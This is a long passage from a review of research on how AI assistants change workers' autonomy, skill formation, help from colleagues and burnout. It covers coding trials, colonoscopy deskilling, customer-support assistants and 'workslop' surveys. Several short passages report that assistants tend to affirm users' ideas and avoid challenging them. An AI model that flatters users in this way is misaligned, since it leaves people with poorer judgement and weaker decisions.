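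In a related experiment with about 270 professionals, described by Penn State, participants who copied and pasted AI answers came to doubt their skills and found the work less meaningful. Neither experiment directly tests decision authority, because people who only confirm or copy answers also do less of the work, and may miss doing it. Both experiments also used short tasks outside participants' normal jobs. On the job, someone might be glad to approve a routine report without writing it, especially if that left more time for work they cared about.

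Klonek and Parker (2025), in *Does AI at Work Increase Stress?*, studied more than 2,700 tweets and found that people's stress was higher where AI had more control over decisions. Stress was lower where people and AI worked together as human teams do, for example by coordinating during a task, and this teamwork also weakened the link between AI control and stress. They used a language model to rate each measure and checked its ratings against human ones.

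The results fit the demand-control model, but tweets are weak evidence about jobs. The study measures both control and stress from what people chose to post, so someone angry about AI may describe it as both domineering and stressful. People also rarely tweet about software they use without trouble. The study is a good reason to measure AI's control over decisions in workplaces, but not a reliable estimate of how much stress it causes there.

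### The case that assistants widen control

An assistant can give people control over parts of their work that they previously had to leave to someone else, as Ye and Ranganathan observed at a technology company. A designer who can build a working prototype no longer has to wait for a programmer to be free, and so has more freedom over the pace and order of the work as well as the method. Similarly, older research found that machine operators did better when they could fix faults themselves.

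Quick access to information has a similar effect. At the medical-device company, a salesperson could use the assistant to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of searching by hand for 40 to 60 minutes. With the time saved, salespeople can decide to prepare for visits they would otherwise have had to improvise.

Junior staff may have the most control to gain, because they depend most on other people. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 interns and junior software developers, who felt more autonomous in tasks they had already mastered. They used to ask senior colleagues how to do something, but now more often asked whether their solution was correct. They chose what to delegate to AI mainly by whether they could check the result. They gave it routine code and tests but kept decisions about the software's overall design.

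People without staff can also delegate tasks to AI. One service worker interviewed for *AI in the Workplace* (2026) looked forward to handing over unwanted tasks without worrying, because "With human colleagues, you cannot always tell them - do this, do that." Seven of the IT workers in the same study expected to keep or increase their autonomy by adapting the AI to their needs.

These are mostly feelings and expectations. The junior developers doubted how much of their new autonomy was their own. A developer who can finish a task only with AI depends less on colleagues but more on the tool, and loses that independence if the tool fails or the employer withdraws it.

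### The case that they narrow it

The opposing argument is that most of this freedom lasts only as long as the employer allows it. A worker who finishes early controls the spare time only until someone raises the target. The employer also usually chooses the tool, owns the logs and decides whether workers must justify a refusal. Requirements like the one at the medical-device company are the clearest example, because even people who were already happily using the assistant changed their behaviour to meet the target. After the company lowered the target, these early users sent fewer queries, and fewer of those were repeated or off-task.

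Control can also pass to the software as people get used to it. The recruiters kept the right to decide but developed fewer of the criteria themselves. As an assistant improves, checking each suggestion seems less worthwhile, and a worker who has always accepted its suggestions may find it hard to explain to a manager why they rejected one. In *AI in the Workplace*, half of the healthcare workers expected to lose some autonomy because AI would make decisions for them. One of them did not mind because it would free up time for other things.

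This argument has an advantage over its rival because, like the autonomy paradox, it explains why people might report more control while losing it. But it is hard to refute because it treats workers' reports of freedom as a symptom of lost freedom. Supporting it requires evidence of what workers can do, such as whether they can turn down a task, refuse a suggestion without explaining themselves or finish at the usual time.

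### What the evidence can separate

The evidence is clearest on the decision to use AI. A requirement to use it removes that choice by definition, and Gong and colleagues show how workers respond. The interviews with junior developers and the observations at the technology company suggest that people who choose what to delegate gain real control over their methods, but neither study had a comparison group. The European surveys link less freedom over pace to software that tracks and directs people, but provide no comparable evidence that assistants reduce it. It is least certain whose judgement prevails, because finding out requires knowing what people would have decided without AI.

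Randomised trials have so far done little to settle whether workers gain or lose control. The main results in Dillon et al. and Ni et al. concern time, output and service quality, not workers' authority to make decisions. AI use was voluntary in both trials, so the findings may not apply to employers who require it.

Both arguments may be correct, but about different workers. A manager or senior engineer who already influences how the organisation works can use an assistant only for the tasks it suits, reject its advice and keep the time it saves. A support worker with a fixed queue and a usage target can do none of these. People with more influence are also more likely to take up AI, so early surveys of voluntary users probably overstate how much control the average worker will gain as employers extend the tools to everyone.

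## Do workers lose skills or gain them?

Some workers learn from AI assistants, while others finish their tasks without learning what the work would have taught them. The best evidence of learning comes from customer support, and of missed learning from programming. It is less clear whether experienced people lose skills they already have. The results of the best-known study, on Polish doctors, have several possible explanations besides skill loss, and a later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss.

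### The kinds of deskilling

The word "deskilling" has three meanings. Workers can lose skills they don't practice, newcomers can fail to learn because AI does the work that would have taught them, and a job can come to require less skill even if nobody in it has become less able. The sociologist Harry Braverman made the third meaning famous in 1974. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes this third kind as a deliberate strategy in which managers shift work to less skilled people to save money and gain control, and uses "skill erosion" for what happens to the workers themselves.

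Over-reliance is different from skill loss, because people who accept a wrong answer from AI may still have the skill to find the right one but not use it.

| Problem | Example: an accountant with software that calculates depreciation | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | Has forgotten how to do the calculation | Worse work without the software than the same person did before |
| Failure to learn | Never learned the calculation | Worse work without the software than a similar person who trained without it |
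| Lower requirements | The firm gives the job to a clerk | Changes in hiring, training and tasks |
| Over-reliance | Accepts a wrong figure they could have caught | Worse work with the software than without it |

Records of AI use cannot separate these problems because, as Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, they cover tasks and output but not whether users become more able to work alone. Experiments can measure that, but so far they have covered only narrow groups and settings, so nobody knows whether AI is eroding skills across the workforce.

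### The Polish colonoscopy study

A standard measure of performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used this rate to study 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

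In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy with AI help.

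However, the doctors saw different patients in the two periods. More of the later patients were men (45 percent, up from 38), which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. They were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for sex and for being over 60 hardly changed the result. The team could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown in 37 percent of cases.

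Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to examine people on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software on. People from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have been busier, although some of these examinations replaced screening. The study had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths.

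The results with the software on give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved before without help. In 20 earlier randomised trials, similar software raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. A change in patients would explain why the rate was low both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that the trials exaggerated the software's benefit because doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

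The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women in the group and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Unusually high rates tend to come down by themselves, which was also a problem in the results for Taobao's top-rated support workers.

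In a published reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be shifting their attention more than losing skill. If software reliably spots growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. This shift is harmless as long as the hospital makes sure doctors can still manage without the software, for example by scheduling practice with it switched off. When Budzyń and two co-authors replied to their critics, they called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

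### Later studies of colonoscopy

The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had detection software, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The team counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

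| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' detection rate barely changed. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software and seemed to keep some of the gain. But those among them with higher detection rates did more of the examinations in the last phase, and the remaining gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for who did each one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations each in that phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest lasting effect.

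Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software, which would make it more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. The studies also used different measures. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so any loss was in finding less serious growths, and the Norwegian trial did not count the smallest growths.

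A Japanese study also found that detection without the software held steady after it was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring, but the study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. In October 2026 a review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. The evidence is too weak to show that AI erodes experienced doctors' skills, but it gives hospitals a reason to check detection rates on days when the software is off.

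### Accountants who had forgotten their work

The evidence that workers lose skills is stronger when they have stopped doing a task for years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied an IT services firm whose management decided to stop using non-AI software that automated the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment (*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, 2018). The firm's accountants had used the software for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks (Lenharo, *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026). Their difficulties disrupted work for clients (UQ SchoolsNet, *AI and skillsets*, 2024).

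In their later paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a vicious circle. Software that works well makes people complacent. They pay less attention to what it does, do less to maintain their own knowledge and check its output less carefully. As a result, their skills erode and they depend more on the software. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". Workers and managers may not notice the loss while the software is running.

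Nobody had tested these accountants before the software arrived, so the study cannot show how much skill each of them lost. Those who joined the firm during that decade may never have learned the tasks, so the problem may include a failure to learn as well as a loss of skill. The study also covers only one firm, where removing the software revealed the problem.

The firm's accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and blamed complacency for the trouble, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024). That view may be reasonable, since relearning a skill that a firm needs once in ten years could be cheaper than maintaining it. The argument fails when people remain responsible for work they no longer understand, or when there is no time to relearn, as in the control rooms Bainbridge described.

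### Learning to program with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Anthropic ran on what people learn while AI helps them. The participants were 52 software developers who used the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Everyone could read instructions and search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards, they all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

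The developers with AI scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. The developers with AI were not reliably faster, although all 26 finished both tasks, while four of those without it ran out of time.

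Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers with AI into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
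| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then let AI take over | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had AI find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The first three groups averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the developers without AI. The other three averaged about 33 percent. So the averages differed more between ways of using AI than between having it and not having it.

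But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, and might have scored well however they used it. Those who kept asking it to fix errors may already have been struggling. The trial shows that access to AI reduced learning in this setting, but not that asking more questions would have prevented it.

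The setting gave people little reason to learn. They received a flat fee, were told to finish as fast as possible and would probably never use Trio again. At work, a developer who will need a library for the next year may try harder to understand it. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the trial cannot show whether the gap lasted.

A newer experiment suggests that coding agents cause a similar problem. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

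Everyone then had to add features using only the chatbot. The agent's users did slightly better overall because they started with more complete games, but they did worse than other students whose first versions were equally complete. Most students still preferred the agent, even though its users rated their own understanding as weaker. Unlike the accountants, they knew they understood less and thought the convenience was worth it.

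### Support workers who kept their gains

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that workers can learn from AI. The study covered 5,172 customer support workers as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent. The most skilled gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

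New workers who had the assistant from the start also improved faster. After two months they were resolving 2.5 issues an hour, a level that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach. By itself, this shows only that people worked better with help.

The assistant occasionally stopped working for a few minutes or hours, which made it possible to measure how workers performed without it. After one month with the assistant, workers finished chats hardly any faster during a failure than they had before they got it, but after three months they were clearly faster. This suggests they had learned from the assistant, because the gain should have disappeared during failures if they had only been copying its suggestions.

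Failures were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The researchers could measure only how long chats lasted during failures, not whether the worker solved the problem. Customers who wrote in during a failure may have had different problems from usual. Still, this study followed people over months in their own jobs, whereas Shen and Tamkin tested people after at most 35 minutes on unfamiliar tasks.

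### Two experiments with consultants

People can also produce better work with AI without gaining lasting skills. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants data science tasks outside their expertise. A randomly chosen group got ChatGPT and brief training in it, while the rest got training in using ordinary online resources. Among the 487 who submitted work, those with ChatGPT scored 49 points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction, on a scale where data scientists average 100. They did no better than the others on technical questions answered afterwards without ChatGPT.

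These consultants did not lose data science skills, since they had few to start with. They also did no worse than the comparison group, which had practised without AI. The main concern from the experiment is that employers might see good work and assume that the person could do it alone.

In another experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 758 consultants do business tasks with or without AI. Those with AI did better on tasks the model could handle but worse on a task beyond its abilities. The worse performance is over-reliance rather than skill loss, because the experiment did not show that the AI users had become less able to work alone. They might have solved the problem if they had not seen the model's answer.

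Skill decay and over-reliance need different remedies. Practice without AI helps against decay, but someone who over-relies on a tool needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. Wiles and colleagues found that using ChatGPT did not teach consultants this. After the experiment, those who had used it were worse than the others at guessing which problems it could solve.

### What decides whether people learn

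Support workers get quick feedback. They send a suggested reply, see how the customer reacts and meet a similar problem soon afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers who followed many suggestions from the start were faster when the AI assistant was down, while those who mostly ignored them were not. A developer who pastes in working code gets much less feedback, because they see only that the program runs.

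This is compatible with Shen and Tamkin's finding that the heaviest users of AI learned least, because the two jobs differ in what people do with a suggestion. A support worker reads a short reply, sends it and has to continue the conversation, so the suggestion becomes an example to imitate. A developer who is given a complete program has nothing to continue. The support workers also had few other ways to learn, since their training consisted of brief weekly coaching. The developers without AI had much better ways to learn, because they had instructions, the web and errors to solve.

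It also matters whether the user or the AI does the thinking, and the best evidence on this comes from education. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. An unrestricted chatbot raised students' scores in maths practice by 48 percent, but they then did 17 percent worse than other students in an exam without it. A version that guided students without giving them the answer raised practice scores by 127 percent and did not lower their exam scores. Unlike the developers' six ways of using AI, access to each version was assigned at random.

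*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) tested a tool that makes beginner programmers explain the code AI has written for them. This protected their understanding but took about 14 minutes.

What workers gain or lose also depends on their experience. A new support worker can learn good methods from an assistant's suggestions, while the best workers already know them and may be tempted to send a merely adequate reply. In a study of six endoscopists (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), those who had trained with detection software performed better in later examinations than those who had trained without it, though with so few people this could reflect differences in talent.

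Inexperience with the task matters more than inexperience in the profession. Most of Shen and Tamkin's developers had coded for at least seven years, but the average score was lower with AI at every experience level because Trio was new to all of them. Experience helped in Balepur's experiment, where students who knew more about web programming understood their code better even when an agent had written it.

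### Lower skill requirements

A job can require less skill even while the people doing it are learning more. If a support worker with two months' experience and an AI assistant performs as well as one with eight months' experience and no assistant, experience is worth less to the employer. The more experienced worker then loses some bargaining power without getting any worse at the job. A quiz would show the skill the novice has gained but not this loss.

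The programming and consulting experiments had similar results. With an agent, Balepur's weaker students met about as many requirements as the stronger ones. BCG consultants who had some coding experience and used ChatGPT matched data scientists in coding and statistics. Employers could respond to results like these by hiring lower-paid people, as Braverman would have predicted, or by giving existing staff more interesting work. None of these studies tracked hiring, so they do not show which happened. In BCG's survey, most workers said AI had taken over their simpler tasks and left them with the complex ones, which would raise the skill their jobs require.

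### Does passive work erode skill?

Karasek predicted that people lose skills in passive jobs, where both demands and control are low. The accountants fit this prediction best, because the software did the difficult parts of the task and made the decisions. But nobody measured demands and control across their whole jobs, and they may have been busy with other work. Their case suggests that people can lose the skill a task once required when that one task becomes passive, whatever the rest of their job is like.

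The Polish doctors are another example of this, if their skill really declined. Colonoscopy remained demanding and the doctors still decided how to carry it out, so having an active job did not protect their skill. Only the search for growths had become more passive, and a questionnaire about the whole job would probably have missed that change.

The developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial had plenty of control, since they could use the assistant however they liked. Some used that freedom to avoid the difficulty and learned little. The developers were also under time pressure, which Karasek counts as a demand. He sees demands as opportunities to learn when people have control, but in this trial the time pressure may have pushed developers to delegate. Karasek's survey measured how fast and how much people worked, not how hard their problems were, which probably matters more for learning.

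The support workers fit the prediction least well. Those who followed more of the AI's suggestions, and so made fewer choices of their own, kept more of their speed without it. Karasek's account covers learning by solving problems but not learning by example. It could still be right about what workers need once they have mastered the basics and have fewer good examples left to copy.

None of these studies varied control by itself. An employer could test that part of the theory by letting a randomly chosen half of its trainees decide when to use an assistant, requiring the other half to use it on every task, and later testing both groups' skills without it.

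## What happens to help from colleagues?

AI assistants now answer many of the small questions that workers used to take to colleagues, but it is unclear whether workers get less support as a result. Social support, meaning whether people can get help when they need it, is the part of the demand-control-support model that researchers have studied least in relation to AI. Most of the evidence is about how much people collaborate, which is different from support because someone can spend all day in meetings without getting help.

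### A teammate for a day

The best experimental evidence comes from *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), a study of 791 commercial and research staff at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Each spent a day in mid-2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial and one research employee, who usually didn't know each other and worked together over Microsoft Teams. Expert judges rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

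The table compares each arrangement with one person working without AI, in standard deviations.

| Arrangement | Quality of the proposal | Rise in positive emotions | Change in negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 | No clear change |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it and felt at least as good about the day, which suggests that AI can replace some of what a teammate contributes. Pairs gained only about 0.15 from AI, less than individuals did, though they should have gained as much if AI only helped people think or write better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues therefore attribute roughly 60 percent of the individuals' gain to AI doing what a teammate would have done. They call this estimate indicative. Pairs may also have gained less because they were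 already doing better and had less room to improve.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, colleagues still contributed something that AI did not. Everyone came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 percent for those with AI. According to the paper, one possible reason is that AI tends to affirm people's ideas, while human teammates disagree with each other. Pairs with AI were also the most likely to produce proposals in the top tenth.

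The results on emotion are weaker evidence about support. Before and after the task, the researchers asked about enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and about anxiety, frustration and distress, but not about whether people felt helped. Participants had also signed up partly to learn about generative AI, so those who worked without it may have been disappointed. A stranger on a video call is a low standard for human support, and a one-day workshop cannot reproduce the help people get from colleagues they have known for years, often when something has gone wrong. Procter & Gamble also gave money to the Harvard institute involved in the research.

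### Questions that no longer reach colleagues

Records of everyday work show a similar shift away from other people. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied what developers did on GitHub, a platform for storing code and managing software projects. Access to GitHub Copilot shifted their activity from project management toward coding, partly because they worked more on their own. The effects were larger for less able developers. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *How AI Is Redefining Managerial Roles* puts the rise in coding's share of activity at 5 percent, based on more than 2.4 million recorded actions.

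Developers may be glad to spend less time chasing colleagues. The GitHub data cannot show whether they also lost support, because the data do not record private conversations or whether anyone was left without help.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Claude, the company's AI, had become the first place they took questions that once went to colleagues. One employee asked far more questions than before, but sent 80 to 90 percent of them to Claude. If that person used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 30 in total, with 85 percent going to Claude, colleagues still get four or five a week. The number they receive has then fallen by about half, rather than by 85 percent.

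The questions people still ask colleagues may be the important ones. Another employee depended on the team 80 percent less but called the remaining 20 percent crucial. Some employees were relieved not to take up a colleague's time. Others missed being needed. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked fewer questions, but thought they now got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed said collaboration in their team had not changed.

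These employees work for the company that makes the tool, and their answers were not anonymous, so they may have played down its faults. They were also unusually early and heavy users. But asking a chatbot first is common elsewhere. MyIQ, which sells intelligence tests and cognitive training, surveyed more than 22,000 employees, according to FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*. Among regular AI users, 74 percent asked a chatbot questions they would previously have asked a colleague. Fifty-nine percent of workers asked colleagues for second opinions less often, and 48 percent said spontaneous conversations had become rarer.

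Once most people ask AI first, asking a colleague may become harder. One Anthropic employee disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" as the usual response to a question. Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* (2025) quotes someone who gets a little annoyed at simple questions that a quick search could have answered. A newcomer who wants to talk a problem through then has to justify the interruption. AI could therefore reduce support from colleagues even for people who rarely use it.

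### "Workslop"

AI can also create work for colleagues when someone sends them a poor AI-written document. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "workslop" for AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance. The sender saves time, but the recipient has to work out what it means, correct it or ask for it again. The Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot also got extra work from other people's use of AI.

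In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online. Forty percent said they had received AI-generated "workslop" in the past month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*, 40 percent of it came from coworkers at the same level and 18 percent went from staff to their managers.

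Workslop also affected how people saw each other. Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers* reports that 53 percent were annoyed to receive it and 22 percent were offended. Nearly half thought the sender was less creative and reliable than before. People may be less willing to help a colleague they see this way, so workslop could reduce support as well as add to demands.

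The survey is better evidence that this happens than of how much time it takes up. Recipients had to guess whether AI had produced the work, and they estimated from memory how long they spent dealing with it. The survey also did not compare it with bad work by people. As Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out, employees were writing poor memos and slide decks long before AI. Recipients would have spent some of those two hours fixing poor work even without AI.

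The headline costs are also easy to misread. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* puts the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40 percent who received workslop, because $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to over $22 million a year. The average across all employees is then about $75 a month. On the same page, BetterUp advertises its own product as a way to get more from AI.

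In a later article, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) blame management more than the technology, and note that workers have come under growing pressure to use AI. Their explanation is plausible, given how many employees of the Chinese medical-device company sent pointless queries to meet a target. Workers who have to show that they use AI but have no time to check the results will probably leave some of the checking to someone else.

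### More collaboration, according to some surveys

Other surveys have found that people who use AI a lot work with colleagues more. In October 2026, Jabra, which makes headsets and video-meeting equipment, published a survey of more than 6,000 knowledge workers in six countries. *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 42 percent said they collaborated more than a year earlier and 13 percent said less. Thirty-nine percent said AI had strengthened their sense of connection with colleagues, while 14 percent said it had weakened it.

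Jabra concluded that AI was broadening work, because 85 percent of respondents were doing more of at least one type of work and only 35 percent were doing less of any type. Respondents were reporting changes over a year, whatever the cause. The evidence that AI was the cause comes from comparing heavy and light users. Among people who used AI several times a day, 64 percent collaborated more than before, compared with 25 percent of light users.

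But those heavy users differ from other workers in more than their AI use. Lagonsin (2026), in *Jabra study finds AI adds work & boosts collaboration*, reports that 30 percent of top managers were heavy users, compared with 8 percent of employees without management duties. Heavy users were also more likely to report an increase in routine tasks, administration, planning and creative work, so their increase in collaboration may just reflect a busier year.

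Gensler (2026) found a similar pattern among more than 16,400 office workers in 16 countries. Those who regularly used AI both at work and in their private lives spent less time working alone and had stronger team relationships than other workers. Gensler designs offices, so it has a commercial interest in finding that AI users need places to meet, much as Jabra has an interest in more meetings.

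These results are compatible with MyIQ's. AI could replace quick questions to colleagues while more projects lead to more scheduled meetings. Total collaboration would then rise, but people would have fewer informal conversations in which they ask for help. In Jabra's survey, only 28 percent of workers said their meetings were mostly for one-to-one coaching and feedback. Extra meetings about status updates or approvals are closer to a demand than to support. Microsoft's logs from the Copilot trial, which did not depend on people's memories, showed no clear change in meeting time, though the assistants in that trial were much less capable than those of 2026.

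### Loneliness

Researchers were studying whether AI makes work lonelier before most offices had chatbots. *No Person Is an Island* (Tang, Koopman and colleagues, 2023) argued that people who interact with AI look for the signals a coworker would give, such as a smile, and do not find them. They may then seek company and help their coworkers more, or they may feel lonely, sleep badly and drink more after work.

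The team tested this in four studies with 794 employees in Taiwan, Indonesia, the United States and Malaysia, using surveys, a field experiment and a simulation. The results generally supported both predictions, that AI use would go with more loneliness and with more help for others. Coworkers could therefore get more help from someone who feels lonelier. The team had also expected the effects to be stronger in people who worry about being abandoned or left out.

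It is uncertain how far these findings apply to current assistants. Tang's team described most AI as interacting with people only "in a uniform way", but chatbots now adapt their answers to the user. That might make the interaction more satisfying, or lead people to replace more of their human contact with chatbots.

The best recent figures come from a US Census Bureau survey in March 2026. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* (Bather, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 6,238 employed adults, who said which of 11 kinds of task they had used AI for at work. For about every three more kinds of task (one standard deviation), people were 1.13 times as likely to feel lonely at least sometimes (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.25). That is equivalent to going from 26 percent, the average, to about 30 percent. People who used AI for more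 kinds of task were also slightly more satisfied with their lives, and were no more likely to be seriously distressed.

The link with loneliness appeared only after Bather and colleagues adjusted for differences such as income. The adjustment is reasonable because AI users were better paid and more often married, and both go with less loneliness. But the Census Bureau surveyed people only once and asked about loneliness in general. Lonely people may turn to AI more readily, or their jobs may be solitary for reasons the adjustments missed. Only about 6 percent of people in Jabra's survey reported loneliness, but it was one of many emotions they could report, whereas the Census Bureau asked how often people felt lonely.

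Working with AI agents may be more isolating than asking an assistant occasional questions. Fung, who heads engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the job "could start being a lonely experience" because everyone on the team worked with their agents so much. The team responded with hackathons and pair-programming lunches. Fung considered both successful and said people learned from watching each other work. This is one manager's judgement, but the remedy is sensible because it restores some of the contact the agents had replaced.

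### Can an assistant's help count as support?

Whether an assistant can replace help from colleagues depends on why support protects people. If support protects them because it solves problems, an assistant that finds the error in a spreadsheet is as good as a colleague who finds it, and it is available at any hour. Some people also find it easier to ask an assistant. Workday, which sells personnel software, found that 37 percent of employees preferred to brainstorm with AI because they feared a colleague's judgement. For someone with an impatient supervisor, an assistant may be the only source of practical help.

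Much of the help that people need under pressure depends on another person's position in the organisation, which lets that person change what the job requires. Suppose an insurance claims handler has 60 files due by Friday and can finish 40. An AI assistant can speed up the work by summarising the files, and it can draft an email asking for more time. A supervisor can move the deadline. A colleague can take over ten of the files and answer for any mistakes in them, or tell the supervisor that nobody could finish 60. An AI agent might process those ten files too, but the handler would still be responsible for the result.

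Colleagues also have their own reasons to help. They may be returning a favor, or they may have noticed that someone has stopped coming to lunch. An assistant's encouragement can improve a person's mood, as the Procter & Gamble results suggest, but it does not give them an ally in a dispute with management. An assistant may also be too agreeable, since people sometimes need a colleague to challenge their ideas. In Workday's survey, 44 percent often or always chose AI because it was faster and did not challenge their ideas.

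An assistant's practical help therefore fits the model better as lower demands, or as more control when it lets people do more by themselves, than as social support. Johnson and Hall predicted the worst health for workers with a heavy workload, little control and nobody to turn to. If an assistant's help counted as support, these workers would appear well supported whenever they had an excellent assistant. The assistant might still protect them to some extent, but none of these studies tested this.

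People can ask each other fewer questions without losing support. The Anthropic employee who takes only the hardest fifth of problems to the team has lost little if the team still has time to help with them. A trainee loses more when colleagues respond to questions by saying to ask the AI, even if the AI answers correctly.

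## Does AI use raise or lower strain and burnout?

AI tools that draft doctors' notes seem to reduce exhaustion, and the evidence on strain is stronger for these tools than for any other use of AI. Surveys of the wider workforce find little average difference in wellbeing between people who use AI and people who don't. Some groups do report more burnout, but it is unclear how much of it AI causes.

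### Two randomised trials of AI note-taking

An ambient AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, which the clinician edits. The journal NEJM AI published two randomised trials of these tools in 2025.

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) helped fund the larger one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). It covered 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties for two months from November 2024. A random third got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third got its rival Nabla, and the rest worked as usual. The table shows how each group with AI differed from the doctors without it, with 95% confidence intervals.

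| Outcome | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
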